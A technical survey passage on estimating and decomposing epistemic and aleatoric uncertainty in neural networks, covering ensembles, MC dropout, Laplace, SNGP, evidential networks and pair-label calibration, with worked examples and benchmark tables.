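Monte Carlo (MC) dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to limit overfitting. Normally all units are on at prediction time, but MC dropout keeps switching them off, so repeated passes over the same input give different outputs. The cost is one training run plus as many passes as the user wants. The method assumes that this artificial noise resembles posterior uncertainty, which can fail even in a very small model. Take a model with one input x and one weight w, which predicts wx. With dropout rate ρ, the output is 0 with probability ρ and wx/(1−ρ) otherwise. Its mean is wx and its variance is

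w²x² · ρ/(1−ρ)

At a dropout rate of 0.2, the variance is a quarter of the squared prediction. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so once w has converged, the variance is the same after a thousand examples as after a million. A deep network can adjust its weights to reduce the dropout noise, but someone still chooses the rate.

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. Suppose training has found weights w* at a peak of the posterior density. The slope there is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion of the log density gives

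log p(w | data) ≈ log p(w* | data) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This is the log density of a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. One draws sets of weights from this Gaussian and makes a prediction with each. Where the loss is flat, the weights can move a long way without spoiling the fit, so the draws vary widely.

For a straight line through the origin with noise variance σ² and a flat prior, the approximation gives the prediction at x a variance of x²σ²/Σxᵢ², which shrinks as training points accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify it. The approximation also assumes that the posterior is a single Gaussian, but a network's posterior can have many peaks. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) note in *Position* that Laplace and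 similar methods often capture only one of them.

### Separating disagreement from noise

However the members arise, the same two formulas split their joint prediction into a noise part and a disagreement part. For numerical outcomes, let member i predict a mean mᵢ and a variance vᵢ, and let m̄ be the average of the means. Imagine picking a member at random and then drawing an outcome Y from its distribution. The deviation Y − m̄ equals (Y − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m̄). Squaring it and averaging over Y removes the cross term, as before, and leaves vᵢ + (mᵢ − m̄)². Averaging over the members gives

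total variance = (1/M) Σ vᵢ + (1/M) Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²

The mean of the variances is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the means is the epistemic estimate.

For classification, let member i predict the distribution pᵢ, and let p̄ be the average of these distributions. The total uncertainty is the entropy of p̄. Since p̄ is an average, its entropy −Σ p̄ log p̄ equals −(1/M) Σᵢ Σ pᵢ log p̄. Subtracting the mean entropy of the members leaves the mean of Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p̄), which is a KL divergence:

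H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ) + (1/M) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. It is zero only when all members agree.

| Two members' predictions | Total entropy (nats) | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), so the averaged prediction alone cannot distinguish them. The members of the first pair are each fairly confident but predict opposite outcomes, while both members of the second assign probability 0.5 to each outcome.

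If one member of the first pair matches the true distribution exactly, the averaged prediction has an excess risk of 0.368, equal to the mutual information. If the true distribution is (0.9, 0.1), both members of the second pair are wrong and their averaged prediction also has an excess risk of 0.368, but the mutual information is zero.

### What disagreement leaves out

The same failure occurs at input 5 of the running example, where the prediction misses the true mean by 4. Suppose the true mean is 10 and three members predict 13, 14 and 15, which average to 14. Their variance is 0.67, but the excess risk is 16.

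The members' own excess risks are 9, 16 and 25, which average 16.67. This exceeds the averaged prediction's excess risk by 0.67, exactly the variance, and the same relation holds for any members and any true mean μ:

(1/M) Σ (mᵢ − μ)² = (m̄ − μ)² + (1/M) Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²

The disagreement is therefore the amount of risk that averaging has already removed. It is not part of the excess risk that remains, but it can still indicate that risk. If the members' errors are independent with mean zero and variance s², the expected excess risk of the averaged prediction is s²/M, so inputs with more disagreement also have more excess risk. An error that all members share adds to the excess risk without adding to the disagreement.

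Shared error also inflates the noise estimate. As the last section showed, a network trained with the Gaussian likelihood tends to output its pointwise risk instead of the noise variance. With a noise variance of 4 at input 5, the three members would output variances of 13, 20 and 29. The decomposition would give an aleatoric part of 20.67 and an epistemic part of 0.67. The total of 21.33 is close to the true pointwise risk of 20, but nearly all the excess risk is wrongly counted as aleatoric.

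To test how much of the error such methods capture, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 synthetic datasets from a one-dimensional function and trained 10 networks on each, from different starting weights. The function oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth with a lot of noise on the right. The variance of the 200 predictions at an input separates into a procedural part, from the random starting weights, and a data part, from the choice of dataset. They used this variance as a reference for eight methods.

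The variance across a deep ensemble of ten networks was lower than the reference variance but roughly matched its procedural part. This is expected because all the networks see the same data. The average variances for five of the methods were as follows.

| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
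| MC dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Laplace | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

Each member of the bootstrap ensemble trained on a random resample of the data. This should have added the missing part of the variance, which comes from the data, but the measured variance did not increase. As expected from the one-weight model, MC dropout's estimate barely changed when the training set grew fivefold, while the reference fell by two thirds. The estimates from the ensembles and dropout were systematically below the reference. Jiménez and colleagues write that this is true of all methods, but Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (which samples weights by simulating a moving particle) overshot the reference many times over. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high Bayesian estimates on small datasets to a failure to learn the function.

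They repeated the comparison on New York taxi journeys, predicting the logarithm of the duration. They divided about 1.2 million training journeys into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The reference variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural, and the deep ensemble's estimate averaged 0.0083. The ensemble's estimate was too low for about 80% of test journeys according to the text, or 70% according to a figure caption.

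The importance of the data part that an ensemble misses may depend on dataset size. In synthetic experiments, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) found that the data part fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, while the procedural part hardly depended on n. If so, an ensemble would capture most of the variance on a large dataset. However, Jiménez and colleagues found that both parts shrank as n grew.

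None of the methods captured the bias. On the left of the synthetic function, the ensemble's members all missed the oscillations in the same way, so they made similar predictions and their noise estimates were too high. With 500 training points, the ensemble's average deviation from the true mean was 0.100, so its average squared error was at least 0.010, but its epistemic estimate was only 0.004. This kind of bias can occur even when the model is correctly specified. Early stopping, weight decay and dropout all limit how closely a network fits its training data, which reduces the variance between networks and pulls them all away from the truth in the same direction. Any of them can therefore lower the epistemic estimate while raising the error.

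The comparison's reference averages over possible training sets, which hides gaps in the actual one, as Wizgall and colleagues point out. A method that reports a large spread in such a gap could be right that uncertainty is high there and still exceed the reference. This objection does not affect the result about bias, which depends only on the distance between prediction and truth. Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and to check for bias separately on held-out data. This advice suits the ensembles, but Laplace estimates can also be far too high.

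### Objections to mutual information, and other measures

A separate criticism concerns the formula applied to the members. Wimmer and colleagues listed properties, or axioms, that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. Besides being non-negative and vanishing when the right distribution is known, it should be

- largest under complete ignorance, which they represent by giving all distributions over the classes equal weight;
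- no smaller when beliefs spread out around the same mean;
- unchanged when beliefs shift without changing their spread.

In a two-class problem where every value of θ, the probability of the first class, is equally plausible, mutual information is only 0.28 bits and the aleatoric part is 0.72 bits. Mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit when θ is either 0 or 1, with equal odds. Wimmer and colleagues find this perverse, because someone who knows that the outcome is deterministic knows more than someone who knows nothing. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

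Mutual information also changes when a belief about a probability shifts without changing width. A belief spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.7 gives 0.039 bits, and one spread evenly over 0.6 to 1 gives 0.068 bits. Wimmer and colleagues compare the first interval with 0.45 to 0.85 and report 0.08 bits for the latter. Integrating the entropy gives 0.043 bits, so the effect in their example is much smaller than they report.

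Wimmer and colleagues' claim that mutual information can fall when beliefs spread out around the same mean appears to be wrong. Spreading leaves the total entropy unchanged, because that depends only on the mean, and lowers the average entropy of the members, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must rise. Their example moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not test the claim. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) also disputes the claim, although four of its five authors co-wrote the original paper.

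Another objection is to the assumption that total uncertainty is the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before training, a learner should have maximal total uncertainty and maximal epistemic uncertainty. If the two maxima are equal, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even if the outcome is a coin flip. Wimmer and colleagues infer that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. When they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of four cases, although the images were no clearer. De Jong and colleagues saw the estimate rise with more data, so it doesn't even change in a consistent direction.

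How much the objections matter depends on what one wants to measure. For a predictor that averages over its own posterior, Paplhám and colleagues showed that mutual information is the expected excess risk under log loss. On this interpretation, the two-point belief should have a high value, because the excess risk of predicting 0.5 is a full bit if θ is 0 or 1, but averages only 0.28 bits if θ could be anything. Shifting a belief changes its mutual information because log loss penalises a given error in probability more heavily near 0 and 1, so the same spread produces more excess risk there. Alamri and colleagues describe this as a difference in geometry, since under squared loss shifting a belief does not change the distances within it. Requiring the measure to stay constant under shifts therefore amounts to preferring squared loss. Mutual information remains valid as a measure of expected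 excess risk despite the objections, but calling it a measure of ignorance is misleading.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives. Sale and colleagues code each class as 0 or 1, apply the variance decomposition to each, and sum the variances of the class probabilities to get the epistemic part. This sum stays constant under shifts but is still not largest for the uniform belief. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification: A Distance-Based Approach* (2023) uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. For an ensemble, the epistemic part is the average distance from the members' predictions to the most central single prediction.

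*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) generalises the decomposition so that each loss produces its own measure of epistemic uncertainty. The Brier score gives the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, summed over classes. Zero–one loss, which counts wrong classifications, gives the average difference between the probability a member assigns to its own top class and the probability it assigns to the ensemble's top class.

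Credal sets drop the assumption that all members are equally plausible. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, and includes in the set every distribution within those limits. With two classes, the width of the interval between the limits is one measure of epistemic uncertainty.

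| Epistemic measure | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.368 | 0.063 |
| Summed variance | 0.32 | 0.045 |
| Average distance to the centre | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Zero–one measure | 0.40 | 0 |
| Interval width | 0.80 | 0.30 |

In the second pair, both members favour the first class, so the zero–one measure is zero. This measure suits someone who only has to choose a class, but not someone who needs an accurate probability.

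Variance can understate disagreement about rare classes. If the members give a class an average probability of 0.01, its variance cannot exceed 0.0099, however much they disagree. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) divide each class's variance by twice its average probability. The resulting terms add up to approximately the mutual information and show which classes it comes from. For the first pair in the table, the sum is 0.32, while the exact mutual information is 0.368. The measure changes when every member's prediction shifts by the same amount, even though their disagreement stays the same. Toure and Stephens defend this as necessary for registering disagreement about rare but dangerous classes, such as severe eye disease.

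The choice between these measures depends on the decision at hand, and Wang and colleagues found that no single representation was best across all measures and tasks. All the measures are calculated from the members' predictions alone and are zero when the members agree, so switching measures cannot reveal an error that the members share.

### Choosing the members and recognising collapse

With few members, the estimated disagreement is very noisy. If the members' predictions are independent draws from a Gaussian, the estimated variance has a relative standard deviation of √(2/(M−1)), as it would for repeated measurements. The table also shows how often the estimated variances would rank two inputs in the wrong order by chance when the true variance at one is twice that at the other, assuming the members' deviations at the two inputs are independent.

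| Members | Relative standard deviation | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 26% |
| 10 | 47% | 16% |
| 50 | 20% | under 1% |

Five members can pick out inputs with extreme disagreement but cannot reliably rank inputs with similar disagreement. The correction for few repeats applies here too, and multiplies the variance by M/(M−1). For the members that predict 13, 14 and 15, it raises the variance from 0.67 to 1, which is still far below 16.

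Mutual information cannot exceed log M, where M is the number of ensemble members, because the outcome can at most identify the member that produced it. The limit for five members is therefore 1.61 nats, although complete disagreement among a thousand classes would give 6.91. Adding a member can widen the interval but never narrow it, so interval widths from ensembles of different sizes are not comparable. Wimmer and colleagues used ten members and found that the general pattern of their results held for other sizes.

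Extra samples take little compute with MC dropout and Laplace. Jiménez and colleagues drew 1,000 for their synthetic Laplace runs, and the estimates were still far too large. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of the approximate posterior's spread more precise, but it does not bring that posterior closer to the correct one.

Members also need to differ in ways the training data don't rule out. Different starting weights provide procedural variation, and resampling the data can add more. Shaker and Hüllermeier relied on resampling to make the 50 trees of their random forest differ. Starting every member from the same pretrained network probably reduces diversity. Toure and Stephens report that transfer learning made the epistemic and aleatoric estimates harder to separate, and they cite the same finding for pretrained ensembles. More diversity is not always better. Stopping each network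 after a few training steps would produce plenty of disagreement, but mostly about things the networks could have learned from the data.

An ensemble has collapsed when its members are nearly copies of one another. Its average then predicts hardly better than a single member, because under squared loss the gain from averaging equals the disagreement. Members trained on ample data should also agree, so low disagreement alone does not prove collapse. A better check is to retrain the ensemble on a small fraction of the data and see whether disagreement rises as accuracy falls. Wimmer and colleagues found epistemic estimates that stayed quite low on small training sets despite poor accuracy. Network size may contribute. Jiménez and colleagues cite work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which epistemic uncertainty collapsed as networks grew.

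Low disagreement with a held-out error higher than noise explains can come from collapse or from shared bias. Training new members on separate subsets of the data helps distinguish the two. If their predictions differ much more than those of members trained on a single shared subset of the same size, the original ensemble was missing the variance due to the choice of training data, and resampling may help. If they still agree on the wrong answer, the bias lies in the model or its training, and adding members of the same kind will not reveal it.

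## Estimating epistemic uncertainty from a single network

Other methods avoid the extra computation of an ensemble by using one network and, in most cases, one forward pass. Some measure how far an input lies from the training data, on the assumption that epistemic uncertainty grows with that distance. Others train the network to output its epistemic uncertainty along with its prediction.

### Distance from the training data

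Distances between raw inputs are often uninformative. For example, moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes thousands of pixel values but hardly changes what it shows. Distance-based methods therefore compare features, which are the values in the network's last hidden layer that the output layer uses to compute the prediction.

Liu and colleagues introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in 2020. It replaces a network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Wizgall and colleagues use a version for numerical outcomes.

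1. The network turns the input x into features h.
2. A set of M random cosine functions turns h into a longer vector φ, whose entries are √(2/M) cos(ωⱼ·h + bⱼ). The random numbers ωⱼ and bⱼ stay fixed during training. They make the product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) approximately exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2ℓ²), which is near 1 for similar features and near 0 for features many length scales ℓ apart.
3. The prediction is a weighted sum of the entries of φ plus a constant. Training fits these weights together with the network and a separate output for the noise variance.
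4. After training, one pass through the training data builds a matrix S from

S⁻¹ = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ / σ̂²(xᵢ)

where λ sets the strength of the prior. The epistemic estimate for a new input is φᵀSφ.

Suppose λ is 1 and a hundred training points share the same features, each with a noise variance of 4. The estimate is 0.04 for a new input with those features, 0.65 for an input one length scale away, and almost 1, the prior variance, for an input three length scales away.

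The matrix S contains no prediction errors, and the training outcomes affect it only through the features and the noise estimates. Distance can therefore reveal missing data but not a bad fit to plentiful data. With plenty of training data near input 5, the epistemic estimate there would be close to zero even if the network fit those data badly, as posterior spread is for the straight line.

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), by van Amersfoort and co-authors, also puts a Gaussian process on the features but approximates it differently. An exact Gaussian process compares every training point with every other, which takes too much computation on a large dataset. DUE learns a small number of reference points in feature space, called inducing points, and a joint Gaussian distribution for the function's values at those points. The prediction and its variance at a new input depend on how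 close the input's features are to the inducing points. Training adjusts the network, the inducing points and the Gaussian process together.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) needs no Gaussian process. One trains an ordinary classifier, computes the features of all the training images and fits one Gaussian to each class. For a new image with features z, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) then calculates the density

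q(z) = Σ q(y) q(z | y)

where the sum runs over the classes and q(y) is the share of class y. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the classifier's output probabilities serves as the aleatoric estimate, but only where the density is high.

An example with one feature and two equally common classes shows the reason for this condition. The classes have Gaussian distributions with means 0 and 4 and standard deviation 1, and the class probabilities in the table come from these two Gaussians.

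| Feature value | Negative log density | Entropy of class probabilities (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (typical of one class) | 1.6 | 0.003 |
| 2 (halfway between the classes) | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| 10 (unlike either class) | 19.6 | about 0 |

Entropy alone would make the input at 10 look as safe as the one at 0. The density separates them clearly, although it also falls somewhat at 2, where the image is ambiguous rather than new. Density is also limited as an epistemic estimate because it has no connection with a loss. SNGP's variance is in the units of squared loss and can be added to a noise variance to estimate the pointwise risk, whereas a log density can only rank inputs. *probly* (2026) describes a related method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which measures the distance from the features to the centre of each class and is not designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

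### Feature collapse and spectral normalisation

These methods fail when the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, a and b, and in the training data the outcome depends only on a. The network can fit the data perfectly with a single feature equal to a. If b always lay between 0 and 1 in training, the input (3, 100) is far from all the training data, but its feature is 3, the same as for (3, 0.5). A Gaussian process or density computed from the features therefore can't distinguish the two inputs.

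Spectral normalisation is the usual remedy. The largest singular value of a weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. After each training update, the method estimates this value and, if it exceeds a limit c, rescales W to reduce it to c. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) explains that this bounds the distance between features by the distance between inputs, so meaningless small changes in the input cannot move the features far.

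An upper bound on stretching alone does not prevent collapse, since a matrix of zeros satisfies it. Residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, provide the missing lower bound. Let a block turn h into h + g(h), where g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1. For two inputs h and h′, g(h) and g(h′) differ by at most c‖h − h′‖, so the distance after the block lies between (1 − c)‖h − h′‖ and (1 + c)‖h − h′‖. If c is 0.5, two inputs that start one unit apart will be between 0.06 and 5.1 units apart after four such blocks.

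The guarantee weakens in practice. Wizgall and colleagues searched over limits between 0.5 and 3, and their blocks set negative values to zero after the addition, which can merge inputs at any limit. Preserving distances also causes some false alarms. If b is irrelevant, a distance-preserving network will still assign high uncertainty to (3, 100). This caution is defensible because the training data don't show whether b matters at 100.

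In the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, the rank correlation between the epistemic estimate and posterior excess risk was 0.65 for SNGP and 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but leaves the network unrestricted. The two methods also build their Gaussian processes differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation. Wizgall and colleagues therefore retuned eight other neural methods with and without it. As a control, they also retuned them with strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to check whether stronger regularisation in general had the same effect.

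They ran each version on 195 tasks, one for each combination of 13 datasets, three priors over true functions and five random seeds. To measure distance preservation, they drew 20,000 random pairs of inputs per task, kept the closest quarter, and calculated the rank correlation between the pairs' distances before and after the inputs passed through the network. The table gives the average change from the original version of each method.

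| Method | Posterior excess risk correlation, spectral normalisation | Same, weight decay | Distance preservation, spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.17 |
| Laplace with a prior on functions | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.16 |
| Error predictor | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.35 |
| Evidential network | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| MC dropout | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.24 |
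| Ensemble on resampled data | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| SWAG | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.24 |

The first four methods, which compute their epistemic estimate from a single network's features, all improved. The deep ensemble and dropout barely changed, which makes sense because they rely on disagreement between networks or dropout masks. SWAG, which samples weights from around the path of the final training steps, got worse.

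Part of the improvement may come from the target becoming easier to estimate. Spectral normalisation cut the squared prediction error of the first four methods by 52% to 62%. A better predictor has a smaller deployment gap, so its posterior excess risk is closer to the posterior variance, which every method in the benchmark tracked better than excess risk. An easier target cannot explain all of the improvement, because the correlation with posterior variance, a target that does not depend on the predictor, also rose by 0.08 to 0.26.

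Better distance preservation is a plausible reason why spectral normalisation helped the two Laplace methods. Among tasks with equal changes in accuracy, their estimates of posterior variance improved more where spectral normalisation preserved distances better. Wizgall and colleagues found no such relation for the error predictor or the evidential network, so it remains unclear why those two methods improved. Deeper networks preserved distances less well without spectral normalisation, and the Laplace methods gained more from it as depth increased. This suggests that spectral normalisation helps big networks more, but does not establish it, because the deepest networks had only four residual blocks and the tuning procedure chose the depth.

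### Networks that output a distribution over distributions

An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities. An evidential network outputs a distribution over the sets of class probabilities that might be true. For K classes this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, with one positive parameter αₖ per class. Writing θ for the class probabilities and α₀ for the sum of the parameters, its density is

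p(θ) = Γ(α₀) / (Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K)) · θ₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ θ_K^(α_K−1)

where Γ extends the factorial to non-integers. The mean probability of class k is mₖ = αₖ/α₀, and its variance is

mₖ(1 − mₖ) / (α₀ + 1)

The ratios between the parameters therefore determine the prediction, and their sum α₀ the confidence in it. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict 0.5, but the variance of the class probability is 0.083 for the first pair and 0.0025 for the second. In Bayesian inference, each observed label adds 1 to the parameter of its class, so α₀ grows with the number of labels observed.

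An evidential network has to learn these parameters from labels. The usual training loss takes an ordinary loss, such as squared loss or log loss, and averages it over the probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution considers possible. With two classes, squared loss and a label y of 0 or 1, the average is

E(y − θ)² = (y − m)² + m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1)

Here θ is the probability of label 1 and m is its mean. The first term is the ordinary loss of the mean prediction. The second is the epistemic variance, which increases the loss for every possible label. The network can reduce this variance by increasing α₀, whatever the data.

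*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows the consequence with a coin. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the loss is smallest when m is 0.7 and α₀ is infinite, which means complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.7. The result is the same after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. A Bayesian who starts from the flat distribution (1, 1) would have the parameters (8, 4) after 10 tosses and (7001, 3001) after 10,000, so the variance would fall from 0.017 to 0.00002.

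The result holds for any convex loss, such as log loss or squared loss, because the loss of an average prediction is then no larger than the average loss (Jensen's inequality). With a concave loss, seven heads in ten tosses would lead to certainty that the coin always lands heads, which the three tails have already ruled out.

According to Bengs and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty is difficult to estimate because the data contain nothing to check it against. A sample of labels can show whether predicted class probabilities are right, because the labels come from the true probabilities. Checking a distribution over probabilities would likewise require a sample of true probabilities for the same input, but each input has only one set. The distribution describes the learner's knowledge, and a loss on labels does not favor an accurate description of that knowledge.

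Many evidential methods add a penalty to prevent infinite confidence. A natural choice is the KL divergence from the output distribution to a prior, and Bengs and colleagues note that the right combination of log loss and this penalty gives exactly the Bayesian posterior. The weight of the penalty is crucial, however. If training minimises the average log loss per toss plus w times the KL divergence from a flat prior, the best parameters for a coin with 70% heads are

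(1 + 0.7/w, 1 + 0.3/w)

The result does not depend on the number of tosses. A weight of 0.1 gives (8, 4), which is correct after ten tosses, but it gives the same answer after ten thousand. To match the Bayesian posterior, the weight would have to be one divided by the number of tosses. A network would need a different weight for each region of the input space, depending on how much relevant data the region contained, and that amount is close to the quantity the network was supposed to estimate.

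Evidential networks for numerical outcomes have a similar problem. They output a distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian, controlled by four parameters. One of them, ν, determines how the predicted variance T divides:

aleatoric = T · ν/(1 + ν)  and  epistemic = T/(1 + ν)

Jürgens et al. showed in 2024 that changing ν while adjusting another parameter can leave the predicted distribution of outcomes exactly the same. Suppose the network has learned the correct pointwise risk of 20 at input 5. Setting ν to 0.25 gives the true division, 4 for noise and 16 for excess risk. Setting it to 4 gives 16 for noise and 4 for excess risk, with the same likelihood for every possible outcome. The division therefore depends on the penalty, not the data. The usual penalty multiplies the absolute prediction error by a term that grows with ν. Because errors are larger at noisy inputs, the penalty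 pushes ν down there, so noise raises the epistemic share.

Wizgall and colleagues found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of a tree-based evidential model had a rank correlation of 1.00, although the true noise and posterior excess risk had a correlation of only 0.29. Both estimates ranked the inputs in the same order, so the second added no information. The evidential neural network was one of the two weakest of 17 methods at ranking inputs by posterior excess risk.

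Jürgens and co-authors also tested evidential models against how much predictions vary when a network is retrained on newly drawn data, and found that the models did not represent this variation faithfully. Density-aware evidential learning is meant to repair the method by adding the density of the features, which gives information about distance from the training data that the loss on labels does not.

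### Training on pairs of labels

The argument against evidential training assumes one label per input. A second label makes it possible to measure part of what a single label hides. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) explains this with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model gives a large group of scans a probability of 0.5. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each one, or half the scans may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the model cannot distinguish them. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the labels are half yes and half no in both cases.

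A second, independent opinion distinguishes the two. If every scan is ambiguous, the doctors disagree on half of them. If every scan is clear, they never disagree. Write p for the true probability of a "yes" for a given scan. The chance that both doctors say yes is p², so over the whole group

P(both yes) − P(yes)² = average of p² − (average of p)² = variance of p

This variance is the average excess risk, under squared loss, of predicting the group's average for every scan.

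| Scans in the group | P(yes) | P(both yes) | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. The network predicts both labels of a pair jointly, which for ten classes means 100 probabilities instead of 10, and training minimises the usual log loss on pairs. To obtain the epistemic variance for an answer y, one compares the probability of y with its probability once the first label is known to be y:

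V(y) = P(y) · ( P(second label is y | first label is y) − P(y) )

Johnson and colleagues compare this with a student who looks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student did not already know it. In the middle row of the table, one doctor's yes raises the probability of a second yes from 0.5 to 0.68, so V is 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09, which equals the variance of p.

They prove that if the predicted probabilities for pairs are calibrated, meaning they match the observed frequencies among inputs the model treats alike, then V equals the average squared error of the predicted probability on those inputs. By Chebyshev's inequality, V also limits how often large errors occur. Among inputs with a V of 0.0025, at least 95% have a true probability within about 0.22 of the prediction.

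Two labels can also check a model that is not calibrated. If f is the prediction and Y₁ and Y₂ are independent outcomes at the same input with mean μ, the average of

(Y₁ − f)(Y₂ − f)

is (μ − f)², which is the excess risk under squared loss. The noise drops out because the two deviations from μ are independent. For numerical outcomes such as those in the running example, the product averages 16 at input 5, where posterior spread and distance from the data are both close to zero. It equals the pair's average squared error minus the two-repeat noise estimate s², so it is another form of the subtraction used earlier. One product is a very rough estimate, with a standard deviation of 12 at input 5 and 21 at input 3, and it becomes useful only as an average over many inputs.

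For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues use this product to correct a model's variance estimates. On a held-out set of pairs, they divide each product by the model's variance estimate and average the results. An average of 3 would mean that the squared errors are three times as large as estimated. Multiplying the variance estimates by an upper confidence limit for this average gives valid error bounds for new inputs from the same population, without assumptions about the true probabilities or the model's quality.

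Johnson and colleagues tested pair training on CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about fifty labels each. They pretrained on other labelled photographs, then used half of the 10,000 images for further training and validation and half for testing. The competing methods used the same training labels but treated the two labels of a pair as separate examples. In a harder version of the task, they added classes and scrambled the central pixels of the images. The table compares each method's average estimated epistemic variance with the average squared error of its probabilities, both summed over classes.

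| Method | Reported variance | Squared error | Reported variance, harder task | Squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP, pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder task while its reported variance stayed the same. Pair training gave average variances close to the true error on both tasks. Johnson and colleagues also grouped images by reported variance and compared each group's variance with its error. On the original task, the mismatch was 0.009 for SNGP with pairs, 0.039 for the ensemble and 0.048 for ordinary SNGP. This is consistent with SNGP's good result in the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, because a rank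 correlation ignores the scale of the estimates. Ordinary SNGP may be enough for a user who only needs to sort inputs, but its variance here was ten times too small to be read as an amount of excess risk.

The pair-trained networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible for a calibrated model. Johnson and colleagues added a small penalty to discourage negative values.

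### Higher-order calibration

Two labels determine the variance of the true probabilities within a group but not the rest of their distribution, which also matters under log loss. Both groups of scans in the next table have an average probability of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09.

| Scans in the group | 2 labels agree | 3 labels agree | 4 labels agree | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
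| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 68% | 52% | 41% | 0.50 |
| 18% at 0, 64% at 0.5, 18% at 1 | 68% | 52% | 44% | 0.44 |

The total entropy is 0.69 in both groups, so the epistemic part is 0.19 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Detecting this difference requires at least four labels per scan.

Ahdritz and colleagues generalise from pairs to k labels per input. Their predictor outputs a mixture, which is a weighted list of possible class distributions, as an ensemble does. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same mixture, the true class distributions occur in the proportions that the mixture gives. For the clear X-rays, the calibrated output is "half at 0, half at 1", and for the ambiguous ones it is "all at 0.5". Under this condition, the average entropy of the mixture's members equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over the group, and the mutual information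 equals the average KL divergence from the true distributions to their mean. The usual ensemble formulas then describe the true distributions and not only the model's predictions, even if the model is misspecified.

An existing classifier can be converted without retraining by sorting held-out inputs into groups with similar predictions and collecting k labels for each input. The share of an input's labels in each class gives a rough distribution for that input, and the collection of these distributions becomes the group's predicted mixture. Two labels per input are enough for the decomposition under the Brier score, which depends only on averages and variances, but log loss requires more.

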